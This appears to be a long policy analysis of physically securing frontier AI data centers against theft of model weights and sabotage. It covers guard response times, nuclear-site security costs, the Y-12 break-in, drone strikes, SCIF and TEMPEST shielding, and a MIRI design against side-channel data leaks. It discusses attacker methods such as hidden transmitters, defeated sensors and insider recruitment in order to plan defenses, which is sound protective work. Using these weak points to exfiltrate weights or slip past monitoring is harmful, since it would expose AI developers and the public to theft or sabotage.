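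Support for confidential computing also varies between manufacturers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs don't yet support it on the accelerator. Anthropic uses TPUs as well as chips from Amazon and NVIDIA, and a thief can target whichever platform is weakest. A company could keep covered models off the weaker chips, but it might then be unable to use much of its computing power for its best work.

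Designers have to include these features before they finalize a chip, and Thiergart and colleagues expect the hardware to take years to develop. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible work on AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for model weights came eighth. For now, a company with a hall full of accelerators has to assume that anyone who can touch them may be able to extract the weights.

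Even an ideal accelerator would leave some gaps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss only inference and warn that insecure backups could defeat the system. For dangerous models, they suggest isolating the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner can't access them directly. This would be very inconvenient for researchers who want to study a model's internals.

### The argument over what to protect

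The main argument for an enclave is that it reduces the number of employees with access to the weights, whom a foreign service could bribe or threaten. A smaller area also needs fewer doors and escorts, and is cheaper to protect. If strict protection added an illustrative 10% to the capital cost of everything it covers, it would add $400 million for a tenth of the example campus, compared with $4 billion for the whole site. The real saving would be smaller because a vetting program and a guard force have fixed costs.

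But attackers can still shut down an enclave that protects every model weight, because most of its power and cooling equipment is outside its walls. Confidential computing doesn't help either, since NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists attacks on availability as outside its system's scope.

An attacker may not need to come near the site. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, warns of cyberattacks on cooling systems and building-management software. In its example, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, and the affected stores had to discard stock. A data hall full of accelerators would have to shut down much sooner than a supermarket if its cooling failed.

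Repairs could then take a long time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that US data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report predicts that China would probably delay shipments of replacement parts after an attack, including generators and transformers. A company can prepare for this possibility quite cheaply by keeping spares.

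Some policy groups therefore argue for much wider protection. ARI (2026) wants the government to protect the AI sector as a whole and designate it critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also calls for that designation and for federal baselines for physical security and cybersecurity. Neither proposal requires SL5 for an entire campus, and shielding a substation against eavesdroppers would waste money.

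The American Security Project also recommends building more data centers for redundancy. This helps against sabotage because a second campus can take over some of the work if the first fails. But it can make theft easier if both sites hold the same weights, because the thief can choose the less secure one. A backup site could instead store an encrypted copy, with the key kept elsewhere until an emergency, though it would still need a hardened hall in which to use the weights.

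Applying the strictest rules to the whole campus would also bring construction workers inside the boundary. On the example campus, 5,000 of them would need top-tier vetting or an escort. Even with one escort for every ten workers, the company would need 500 escorts with top-tier vetting, which is probably far more people than it needs to run an enclave. These escorts would be allowed into the Red Zones on their own authority, so extending the rules to protect the transformers would give a foreign service hundreds more people to try to recruit.

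Using different boundaries for theft and sabotage makes more sense. Every hall that may hold covered weights needs the full set of controls. The power and cooling equipment needs guards, secure control systems and spare parts. Its technicians should not be able to enter the halls just because they work on the same campus. If a company trains covered models across most of its accelerators, the enclave will include nearly all the halls, and the choice between an enclave and a hardened campus will mostly concern the land and equipment between the buildings.

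Neither boundary does much to protect research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting the most valuable ideas from a capable state could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A company that fears losing its methods more than its current model may have to secure its researchers' offices first, even if its campus is much more expensive.

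## Guards, fences and armed response

Whichever boundary a company chooses, it needs guards who can reach an intruder in time. A fence alone can only delay a determined attacker, and someone with bolt cutters can get through chain link in under a minute.

### How much delay a site needs

High-security sites combine sensors that detect an intruder, barriers that delay him and guards who respond. The guards arrive in time if

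delay left after detection > time to check the alarm + time to arrive

Delaying attackers gives guards more time to respond only if the attackers have already been detected. A wall that takes ten minutes to break through doesn't help if the first alarm sounds when the attackers are already on the other side.

Suppose the example campus is a rectangle of 2 by 1.5 kilometers, with a 7-kilometer fence and one guard station in the middle of a long side. The farthest corner is 2.5 kilometers away by road, which takes a little under four minutes to drive at 40 kilometers per hour. Checking the alarm on camera takes another minute, and getting in and out of the vehicle takes just over a minute, so the guards need about 6 minutes in the worst case. The table's other assumptions are that attackers need half a minute to cut the fence, cover 150 meters a minute with their tools, and need 5 minutes to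 break through a hardened door.

| | Hall 300 m from the fence | Same hall, but the fence sensor fails | Transformer 100 m from the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | At the fence | At the hall door | At the fence |
| Delay after the alarm | 7.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Guards arrive after | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Result | 1.5 minutes early | 1 minute late | Almost 5 minutes late |

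One broken sensor can make a working design fail. The table somewhat understates the guards' chances of stopping theft, because they only have to catch the thief before he escapes, and he still needs time to remove the drives and run back to the fence. To stop sabotage, they have to arrive before the damage is done.

Responders can't close a gap of almost 5 minutes at the transformer by driving faster. The owner could build a strong enclosure around the transformer, post guards next to it or keep a spare. Only the enclosure and the spare help against someone with a rifle outside the fence, because he faces no delay.

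A 6-minute response also exceeds the 5-minute limit that the SL5 draft sets for rooms where secrets are not locked away. A second guard station on the opposite side would cut the longest drive to 1.75 kilometers and the response time to just under 5 minutes.

A long fence also produces many false alarms. If each 100-meter section had one a day, from an animal or a gust of wind, the guards would have to check an alarm about every 20 minutes, day and night. They may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

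### Which attackers to plan for

The delay also depends on who is attacking. A door that holds for five minutes against two people with hand tools might hold for a few seconds against a dozen with explosives. Nuclear regulators therefore write a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat.

Public rules require US commercial reactors to defend against well-trained attackers who are willing to die. The attackers may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider, but the exact size of the group is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required at least ten armed responders on site at all times, and it tests them with mock attacks. To cover gates, patrols and shifts as well, a reactor site typically employs about 150 security officers.

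Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that some former officials and industry insiders want data center security to move closer to that of nuclear plants. Nuclear-plant security would probably help against a small covert team, which would look much like a terrorist group to the guards, but it isn't designed for open military attack. The rules don't require commercial reactors to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, and leave that defense to the U.S. government.

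AI campuses have no official design basis threat. Bloomberg Government reports that data center owners largely set their own physical security, and that as of April 2026 the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new requirements. RAND's SL5 list includes several armed guards but doesn't specify how many attackers they should be able to defeat, so a company can't use it to work out how many guards it needs.

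### What nuclear sites pay

The best US precedent for guarding something a state badly wants is the nuclear weapons complex. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, has a security budget of $1.245 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the department's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. More than 2,200 guards protect over 6,000 buildings and 60,000 people. The NNSA asked for $1.306 billion for 2027, but Congress sets the amount in an annual spending act, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* explains.

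The guards account for $666 million of the 2026 budget, or about $300,000 each, including pay, training, weapons and vehicles. Most of the rest goes to cameras, barriers, clearances, planning and the protection of classified information. Another $64 million pays for tracking nuclear material, which an AI company wouldn't need to do.

Figures for individual sites are patchy and come from different years.

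| Site | Guards | Yearly security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pantex, Texas (assembles warheads) | About 450 (before 2014) | |
| Y-12, Tennessee (processes and stores uranium) | Just over 360 (2018) | About $150 million (2012) |
| Lawrence Livermore, California (weapons laboratory) | | About $100 million (2026) |
| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado (stores spent reactor fuel) | About 27 | Up to $4.4 million (October 2025 to September 2026) |

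The Pantex guard count comes from an old Pantex announcement about a labor agreement, and the Y-12 count comes from ExchangeMonitor's *CNS, Union Agree on New Five-Year Contract for Y-12 Guards* (2018). Both counts include only guards covered by a union contract. The Livermore cost comes from the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026).

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is probably the closest match for an AI campus. Its main site covers roughly a square mile, and it runs classified supercomputers but no longer stores large amounts of weapons-grade material. The $100 million it spends on security each year equals 0.25% of the example campus's capital cost.

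### How many guards 50 posts need

Keeping one guard at a post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time guard works about 1,800 hours a year after vacation, sick leave and training, so each post needs about 4.9 guards, and 50 posts need about 243.

A site this large could easily use fifty guard posts. The example campus could have two at each of ten halls, three at each of four gates, four in the alarm center, four on patrol and ten in a response team. More halls or separate entrances for construction crews would raise the number.

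The Department of Energy's *Task Order GS-07F-0442N/89243221FEM400010* (2025), the guard contract for Fort St. Vrain, sets a price of $66.30 per hour for an armed officer, including benefits and the contractor's overhead. It covers enough hours to keep about five officers and one supervisor on duty around the clock. It bills 1,880 hours a year for a full-time manager, so the assumption of 1,800 hours per guard is reasonable.

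| Method | 50 posts, per year |
|---|---|
| Hourly rate only ($66.30 × 438,000 hours) | $29 million |
| Fort St. Vrain's full cost per post, including managers, training and overtime | $36 million |
| NNSA's cost per guard | $74 million |

The top figure is 2.5 times the bottom one mainly because the NNSA maintains heavily equipped forces that can fight off an assault, while a contractor at Fort St. Vrain watches a small storage site. A campus that expects state attackers should budget closer to the NNSA's figure. Prices can also rise quickly. Fort St. Vrain's hourly rate has risen 37% in less than four years, from $48.45 in early 2022.

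Even $74 million is less than 0.2% of what the example campus costs to build, so a company that can afford the campus can easily afford the guards. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that the United States needs an additional $2 billion for the cyber and physical defenses of AI data centers by 2030. But guards alone would cost that much in one to three years if 25 one-gigawatt campuses each had 50 posts.

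Recruiting enough guards would probably be harder than paying them. Twenty-five gigawatt campuses would need about 6,000 armed guards, almost three times as many as the NNSA employs, and the companies would have to train and vet them while competing for the same people.

### Y-12

Spending heavily on guards, fences and armed response doesn't guarantee that they work. In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12 and reached the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on its outer wall. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites.

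The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the sensors raised alarms but nobody checked them properly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked an alarm with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow, and missed the trespassers even though the camera showed them cutting through the barriers. A fixed camera that covered the area had been broken for about six months. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

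The activists had cut through three fences before any guard saw them in person. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the first guard took 20 minutes to arrive. He stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. In those 20 minutes, a thief inside a data hall could have copied the 2-terabyte model onto a fast portable drive.

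Some of the causes were financial. The NNSA had dropped an extra barrier around the building during construction, which some officials blamed on the budget. Others thought the building was strong enough without it, and the activists never got inside. The guard contractor had also ended nightly patrols of the interior and planned to cut 70 jobs.

An $85 million program to improve security delayed repairs to the old equipment because maintenance workers had to install the new equipment. One company ran the cameras and alarms while another employed the guards. Federal officials saw daily lists of broken equipment but believed they couldn't force the contractor to fix it as long as the contractor had a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look.

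Official reviews had missed most of this. The NNSA gave the site's security high ratings based on reports that relied on the contractors' own assessments. A separate review two months before the break-in found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that even after the break-in, an inspector found a patrol vehicle containing a copy of a test that guards were due to take the next day.

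These problems could all occur at an AI campus, where new halls go up beside working ones and people get used to seeing strangers with tools. Under the SL5 draft's self-certification, the company would also assess its own guards. Unannounced mock attacks by outsiders would be a better test and would cost very little compared with the guard force.

### What private guards may do

Guards at an ordinary US company have roughly the same powers as other citizens, though the details vary by state. They can refuse entry, detain someone for the police and use reasonable force. In most states, they may shoot to protect a life but not just to stop a theft, even of a model worth billions. Texas, where the Abilene campus is located, gives property owners more leeway to shoot thieves, especially at night.

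Guards at nuclear weapons sites have broader powers, although many of them work for private contractors. Federal law lets them make arrests, and Department of Energy rules allow deadly force to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon or weapons-grade material. Congress could give guards at AI campuses similar powers, but companies can't grant these powers.

The law restricts companies even more in dealing with drones. A company may watch for them with radar and cameras, but US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Companies also may not jam a drone's radio signals. Congress has given counter-drone powers to several federal agencies, including the Department of Energy for its nuclear sites. In December 2025, it extended some of these powers to trained state and local police.

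Police a few miles away will usually arrive too late to stop a drone. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone would cover the 300 meters from the fence to a hall in 11 seconds. Even radar that detected it 3 kilometers out would give less than two minutes' warning. A campus would therefore need officers with counter-drone equipment permanently on site, or a change in the law. The NNSA can buy its own counter-drone equipment, and the Department of Energy describes substantial investments in new systems, which it tests at a dedicated range in Idaho.

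### Drones and missiles

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Iran also warned that other US technology companies could be next.

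Gates, fences and armed guards make no difference to an attack from the air. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, jamming and air defense as possible measures, but warns that they are costly and may not work against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. The UAE already had modern American air-defense missiles when the drones struck. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data center can do little to protect itself from a bomb dropped by an F-16.

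Shooting down missiles and threatening retaliation are jobs for a government, but a company can limit the damage from an attack by putting walls between transformers, so that one explosion doesn't destroy several, and by storing its spares off-site.

That division makes physical security at a US campus easier to manage. An open missile strike on American soil would be an act of war, and the threat of retaliation makes it unlikely. The owner's guards and barriers matter most against attacks that a state could plausibly deny.

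### Sabotage for the price of a car

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, describes an attack that a state might be able to deny. In November 2024, Gladstone AI visited a large data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to look for weaknesses. One operator said that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data center's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. On that basis, the paper concludes that an attacker could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months by spending $20,000 to $30,000.

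It is hard to know how much weight this deserves, because nobody tested the attack and the public version leaves out the weapon, the component and most of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the attack would work or whether other data centers share the weakness. The cost and the repair time each come from one person's estimate, and the operator assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts.

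The basic idea is still plausible because so much power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown or launched homemade explosives at generators and other power equipment. The Gulf strikes don't show whether six months is realistic, because although Bloomberg Government describes the resulting outages as temporary, a cloud company can move customers to another site long before it repairs a building.

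Even if the claim is right, protection may not have to be expensive. One of the operators said that simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. The authors recommend having people with experience of such operations look for weaknesses during the design stage. This seems worthwhile even if the original estimate is far too high, because a few consultants cost almost nothing next to a $40 billion campus. The authors also want security to be good enough that the United States can identify who was behind an attack and credibly threaten to retaliate. Cameras and sensors would then be useful even where guards arrive too late.

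### When a foreign state supplies the guards

At a campus abroad, the armed guards may work for the host government or for a local company that depends on it for a license. They may be just as good at stopping terrorists, and a host state can provide air defense and arrest powers that a private company lacks. But the guards ultimately take orders from a government with its own interests in what the campus contains.

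When the threat is theft, the host state becomes a possible attacker. Its guards know the patrol routes and camera positions and could let an intelligence team through the gate. Barriers that delay intruders are then of little use, because the people who are supposed to respond to the alarm are helping them. The host may not even need to act secretly, since local law can compel a company to hand over data or change how it operates, as Brookings points out.

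An agreement with the host can set out staffing and response times, but Brookings says no agreement can guarantee a site's physical safety. US support is also uncertain. The American Security Project says no legal framework defines what security the US government owes privately owned AI sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack shuts one down.

A company could leave the outer fence to the host's guards and have its own staff control the hall doors and cameras, with a live video feed to another country. It would then at least find out if the guards let someone in. It could also keep the encryption keys abroad and stop supplying them in a crisis. That would protect stored copies of the weights, but any weights already decrypted in the accelerators' memory would remain exposed until someone cut the power.

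## Shielded rooms and classified-grade construction

Guards can only stop people, but information can also leak out of a building through its walls, cables and pipes. A classified-grade room blocks those leaks. Most such rooms are offices, so most of the price evidence comes from buildings that look little like a data hall.

### What changes in the walls

The US government's construction rules for SCIFs, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), add fairly simple requirements to the solid walls and locked doors of an ordinary data hall. The suggested wall has three layers of gypsum board on metal or wooden studs. Builders offset the seams of the two inner layers, fill the gaps between the studs with sound-absorbing material, and seal the wall along the floor and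 ceiling. If classified material is stored in the open and the site has no outer layers of security, they add steel mesh or plywood to slow a break-in. Floors and ceilings must block sound and resist forced entry as well as the walls do.

A government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and calls for radio shielding only if the equipment's signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the site controls. The shield can be as simple as a layer of foil behind the gypsum board. Under these rules, a hall far from the fence might need no shielding, whereas the SL5 draft calls for it around every Red Zone.

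Metal stops most radio waves easily. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from an AI safety research institute, gives figures that imply a 1-millimeter steel sheet absorbs more than 1,000 decibels at 800 megahertz. The SL5 draft specifies only 100. But at 1 kilohertz, the bottom of the draft's range, the same sheet absorbs only a few tens of decibels, so the steel would have to be thicker. At higher frequencies, nearly all leakage is through seams and openings, and a data hall needs many openings.

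| What crosses the wall | Why it is a weak point | Common defense |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Radio waves fit through large openings | A honeycomb of narrow metal tubes; bars to keep people out |
| Electricity | A cable can carry fast signals as well as power | Filters; a single entry point for all cables |
| Cooling water | Metal pipes and the water itself conduct electrical signals and sound | Grounding, or a section of pipe that doesn't conduct |
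| Optical fiber | The light could carry data that nobody is monitoring | Equipment at the boundary that receives the light and sends it out again |

The honeycomb works because air can flow through a narrow metal tube, but a radio wave can't travel far through one much narrower than half its wavelength. At 10 gigahertz, the top of the draft's range, half a wavelength is 1.5 centimeters.

### Heat, water and power at AI densities

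A SCIF used as an office needs a few air ducts and an ordinary power supply. If the example campus had ten equal halls, the computing hardware in each would turn about 77 megawatts of electricity into heat. The table shows what it would take to remove that heat, assuming that air warms by 15°C and moves through the openings at 3 meters per second, and that water warms by 10°C and flows at 2 meters per second.

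| | Flow | Size of the openings, one way |
|---|---|---|
| One hall, all air | 4,300 cubic meters per second | 1,400 square meters |
| One hall, all water | 1.8 cubic meters per second | 0.9 square meters |
| One rack of 140 kilowatts, all air | 7.7 cubic meters per second | 2.6 square meters |
| Same rack, 85% water and 15% air | 1.2 cubic meters per second of air | 0.4 square meters for air |

Covering 1,400 square meters with honeycomb would be impractical, but liquid cooling needs only a pair of pipes about a meter wide. The operator can cool the remaining air inside the hall with chilled water, so the air never has to leave. Shielding individual racks, as the draft requires in a Weight Enclave, is practical only with liquid cooling, because a rack cooled entirely by air would need openings about twice the size of its front door.

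Builders can ground a metal cooling pipe where it passes through the shield, but sound can still travel through the water inside. MIRI suggests interrupting the water by letting it fall through air inside a transparent tank. For eight racks, that means about 27 liters per second, enough to fill a bathtub in six seconds. This may work, but it would be unusual to put an open tank of water next to $32 million of electronics. The cooling loop would also lose pressure at each tank, so each one would probably need its own pump.

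Power lines are probably the most expensive opening to protect. A filter lets through the slow 60-hertz current that runs the machines and blocks faster signals. According to MIRI, filters that cut off close to 60 hertz would waste a lot of power, and every 1% lost on the example campus is 10 megawatts. Commercial TEMPEST filters therefore usually let through frequencies up to the kilohertz range. MIRI proposes masking signals in this unfiltered range with random electrical noise, and using a sensor that subtracts the known noise pattern to detect any remaining signal.

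MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight racks, or about 44,000 on the example campus. A company that shielded only the halls could filter a few large supply lines instead of each of these cables.

Designers have to plan for all this early. Adamo Security, which sells secure rooms, warns in *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* that a late demand for shielded air ducts can cause major delays or a complete redesign. The builder DAVIS Construction advises owners in *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) to leave time for ordering materials, testing the shield and repairing it if it fails.

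### What SCIFs cost per square foot

The most useful official comparison, though old, is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). Planners using it estimate how much a SCIF adds to the price of an ordinary military office by adding up factors for size, shielding, location and labor, then multiplying the sum by the ordinary price.

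For a SCIF of more than 50,000 square feet in the United States, the added cost factors total 0.7 without radio shielding and 1.4 with it, so a shielded SCIF would cost 2.4 times as much as an ordinary office of the same size. Shielding adds as much as all the other construction requirements together, so a fence far enough out to make shielding unnecessary could save many times its own cost. These factors exclude the cost of security staff during construction.

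The guidance expired in 2014, and the Corps meant it only for early budgets. Current prices are higher, averaging $350 to $1,000 per square foot according to *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade article in Area Development. The article also predicted that a revision of ICD 705 would add more protection against radio emissions, which would raise prices.

A recent government building falls within that range. The National Security Agency (NSA) is building a 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, Maryland, entirely to SCIF standards. The NSA's budget request, *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025), puts the cost at $751 per square foot. Protection against terrorism adds $28 million, and clearances and escorts for builders add $10 million. With parking, site work and other costs, the total has reached $965 million, including an $80 million increase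 in October 2024. The NSA expects construction to run from July 2024 to November 2028.

A rough estimate for the example campus assumes that it has 4 million square feet of buildings and that the $751 per square foot excludes radio shielding, which does not appear in the request. Dividing $751 by the Corps's factor of 1.7 gives $442 per square foot for an ordinary office.

| | Extra cost per square foot | Extra cost for 4 million square feet | Share of $40 billion |
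|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF without radio shielding | $309 | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| SCIF with radio shielding | $618 | $2.5 billion | 6% |

The percentages are small because the campus already costs $10,000 per square foot, including the accelerators. A requirement that more than doubles the price of an office therefore adds proportionally little to the price of an AI campus.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It combines a ratio from 2012 with a price from 2025, both from buildings designed for people. Leaving out the large filters and pipe openings, as well as the separate shielding for each rack, could make it too low. It may also be too high, since data halls have fewer doors and internal walls than offices and the same few designs repeat across a campus.

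### The Utah Data Center

The NSA has also built a large data center near Salt Lake City. It uses 65 megawatts, about two-thirds as much as one hall on the example campus. In January 2011, the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) put the cost at $1.2 billion, while the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Corps Plays Role in Cybersecurity* (2011) put it at $1.5 billion. The two agencies were probably counting different things. In October 2013, *Electrical problems at NSA's new data warehouse* (McCombs and Foy, 2013) put the cost at $1.7 billion.

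That is $18 million to $26 million per megawatt. Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Plans $1.6 Billion Utah Data Center* described an earlier plan for 70 megawatts at $1.6 billion, or $23 million per megawatt, so there is no clear sign of a large overrun. The example campus costs $40 million per megawatt, but much of that is for accelerators, and it is unclear whether the Utah figures include any computers.

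Cost per square foot is even less helpful here because it depends on which floor area is counted. The engineering firm Jacobs lists 100,000 square feet of data hall and 1.35 million square feet of technical and office space at the site on its project page, *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah's growing digital economy*. The $1.2 billion comes to $12,000 per square foot of data hall, or about $830 per square foot of all the space combined.

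The NSA's new data center was due to open in October 2013. Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center* (2013), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that ten electrical failures in 13 months had destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment and would delay operations by a year. The NSA told KUNC that it had dealt with the failures (*NSA Says It Has Mitigated Meltdowns*).

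Neither report lists shielding or any other security measure as a cause. The delay mostly shows how long a fault in ordinary electrical equipment can hold up an expensive building. The Utah facility shows that a government can build a secure data center of this size at a price AI companies could afford, but the public figures don't separate out the cost of security.

### The Uranium Processing Facility

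The NNSA is building a facility at Y-12, the nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, to process enriched uranium. GAO, Congress's audit office, has tracked the project's costs for years, and the table's estimates come from its 2025 report, *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise*.

| Year of estimate | Cost | Expected full operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $1.1 billion | |
| 2007 | $1.4–3.5 billion | |
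| 2010 | $4.2–6.5 billion | |
| 2018 | $6.5 billion | 2026 |
| 2024 | $10.35 billion | 2034 |

The latest estimate is more than nine times the first, before adjusting for inflation, and covers less of the planned work. The facility was meant to replace four old buildings, but in 2012 the NNSA postponed moving the work of three of them. Later that year, it found that the planned equipment would not fit inside the new building because the contractor had managed its subcontractors' designs badly. Raising the roof to make room would cost an estimated $540 million.

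GAO lists four root causes for the increase since 2018, and security isn't one of them. The largest was poor performance by the contractor, including $770 million in extra subcontractor costs. Work crews had to keep changing their plans when equipment arrived late. A shortage of workers and higher purchasing costs added more than $330 million. The other two causes were the pandemic and budget shortfalls after the contractor reported its overruns late.

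The facility's cost is almost no guide to the price of a secure wall, because much of it comes from handling uranium safely, and an AI campus has no uranium. The facility is also an extreme case even for the NNSA. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) attributes about 80% of the agency's $4.8 billion in overruns on major projects under construction to two of the facility's buildings. Still, seven other projects in that group had overrun or were expected to overrun by more than 20%.

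This project shows the risk of constructing an unusual building before its contents are settled. The Department of Energy approved the 2018 estimate with 85% confidence, and the cost then rose by 59%. The site preparation and electrical substation, which were much more ordinary work, came in under budget. A shielded hall could also exceed its budget if the next generation of racks needs larger pipes or heavier cables than the designers allowed for. If shielded construction on the example campus overran by 59%, its cost would rise from $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion, or about 10% of the capital cost.

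### A much cheaper estimate

MIRI's estimate is far lower, at $35,000 to $150,000 for the materials to shield a group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The example campus would have about 700 such groups, so the materials would cost $24 million to $104 million.

The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group. Cables, pipes and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, which weaken both radio waves and ultrasound. Jammers inside fill the space with radio noise, and sensors monitor for unexpected signals. The steel for an enclosure costs less than $450. MIRI expects most of the money to go to power filters and perhaps to the jamming and monitoring electronics.

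MIRI designed this to check compliance with a future treaty on AI. In that scenario, a country agrees to let inspectors monitor its data centers but may hide equipment in them to send data out unseen. Inspectors don't have to stop every leak. They only have to keep leaks so slow that cheating is pointless, and they can use the standard formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry:

maximum data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

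A defender can therefore weaken the signal or add noise. Keeping the rate below 1 kilobit per second on a channel 1 gigahertz wide requires a signal about 62 decibels weaker than the noise. Jammers provide much of that difference, so the walls can be much simpler than those of a 100-decibel enclosure.

#### Small leaks add up

The design allows leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a compressed 0.25-terabyte copy of the example model would take almost 13 years to leak. But a campus may hold the same weights in hundreds of places. If all 700 groups leaked different parts of the model at that rate, the whole copy would be out in about a week. Protecting a compressed copy for a year would require keeping the combined leak below 63 kilobits per second, or about 90 bits per second for each group.

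That is a worst case, because a thief would need hidden equipment in every group and a way to pick up all the signals, some of which the walls of the hall would block. But it means a company can't simply adopt a leak limit chosen for a treaty.

The threat of discovery is also a weaker deterrent against weight theft. MIRI can rely on it because a country that wants to stay in a treaty loses if inspectors find a single hidden transmitter, but an intelligence service that has already copied the weights can live with being caught. On the other hand, a company protecting its own weights controls the building and can search it whenever it likes, which treaty inspectors can't.

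#### What the materials price leaves out

Nobody has built the design. It comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI calls the price list a work in progress. The filter prices are especially uncertain because manufacturers mostly make these filters to order, while the estimate assumes production for AI data centers worldwide. MIRI also sets aside whether running jammers is legal.

The estimate excludes guards and inspections, although the design depends on both. MIRI notes that taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware, as much as the low estimate for shielding the entire campus. A sample of ten wouldn't find much either. The chance of finding at least one bad rack is

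1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of racks with hidden equipment and *n* is the number inspected, assuming inspectors never miss anything. If 1% of the racks were bad, ten inspections would have a 10% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would take about 300 racks, worth $1.2 billion. Inspections that leave the racks intact would be far cheaper but could miss well-hidden devices.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

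The estimate based on SCIF prices, $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion, is 12 to 100 times MIRI's. Much of the gap exists because the two estimates cover different things. The SCIF estimate covers every square foot of the building and includes labor and the walls, floors and doors that keep people out. MIRI prices only the parts for the space around the racks and assumes that someone else keeps intruders away. MIRI also accepts some leakage and assumes mass production, whereas a SCIF is usually a one-off that an official must approve.

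The cheap design could still be valuable because operators could add it to existing halls. If a prototype worked, it might replace some of the radio shielding that doubles the extra cost of a SCIF, but it would not replace the sealed walls or controlled doors.

Neither estimate covers the SL5 draft's 100-decibel enclosure around every rack in a Weight Enclave. MIRI says some existing enclosures reach 100 decibels between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, but that it would be complicated to do the same with the airflow, power and fiber of an AI rack. The draft's range also starts at 1 kilohertz, which is 100,000 times lower. There seems to be no public price for an enclosure that meets all these requirements. At an illustrative $100,000 each, enclosures for the example campus's 5,600 racks would cost $560 million, or 1.4% of the capital cost. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $2.8 billion,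 or 7%, so a company would have more reason to worry about whether anyone can make thousands of them in time than about the price.

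## Keeping a site secure while thousands of workers build it

The security of a shielded wall depends on the people who build it. Someone left alone for a few minutes can hide a small transmitter in a cable tray or leave a gap in the shielding behind a panel, and the weakness can last as long as the building. Guards and alarms introduced on opening day are too late to prevent this. IAPS lists tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation among the attacks that the industry neglects.

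A hidden device in a data hall probably couldn't steal a model by itself. But it could pick up stray signals, or let a hacked machine send out data without using the capped network connection. A saboteur might prefer a power unit that fails on command. Such devices can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1984, the United States found that bugs in typewriters at its Moscow embassy had been transmitting for years, according to the Congressional Record (1990). The typewriters had traveled to Moscow in an unsecured shipment.

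### The rules for building classified rooms

A site security manager writes a construction security plan for a SCIF, and the government official who will later approve the room has to accept the plan before the agency or company awards the construction contract. The manager then inspects the site periodically and reports any violation within three business days. On a large project, this can be a full-time job.

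The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets much stricter rules for SCIFs abroad than for those in the United States.

| Step | United States | Abroad, at the highest threat level |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | No special rules | Inspected, picked at random, or bought and shipped securely; locked storage |
| Main construction | US companies, preferably with US citizens | US companies and citizens; trained observers watch anyone without a clearance |
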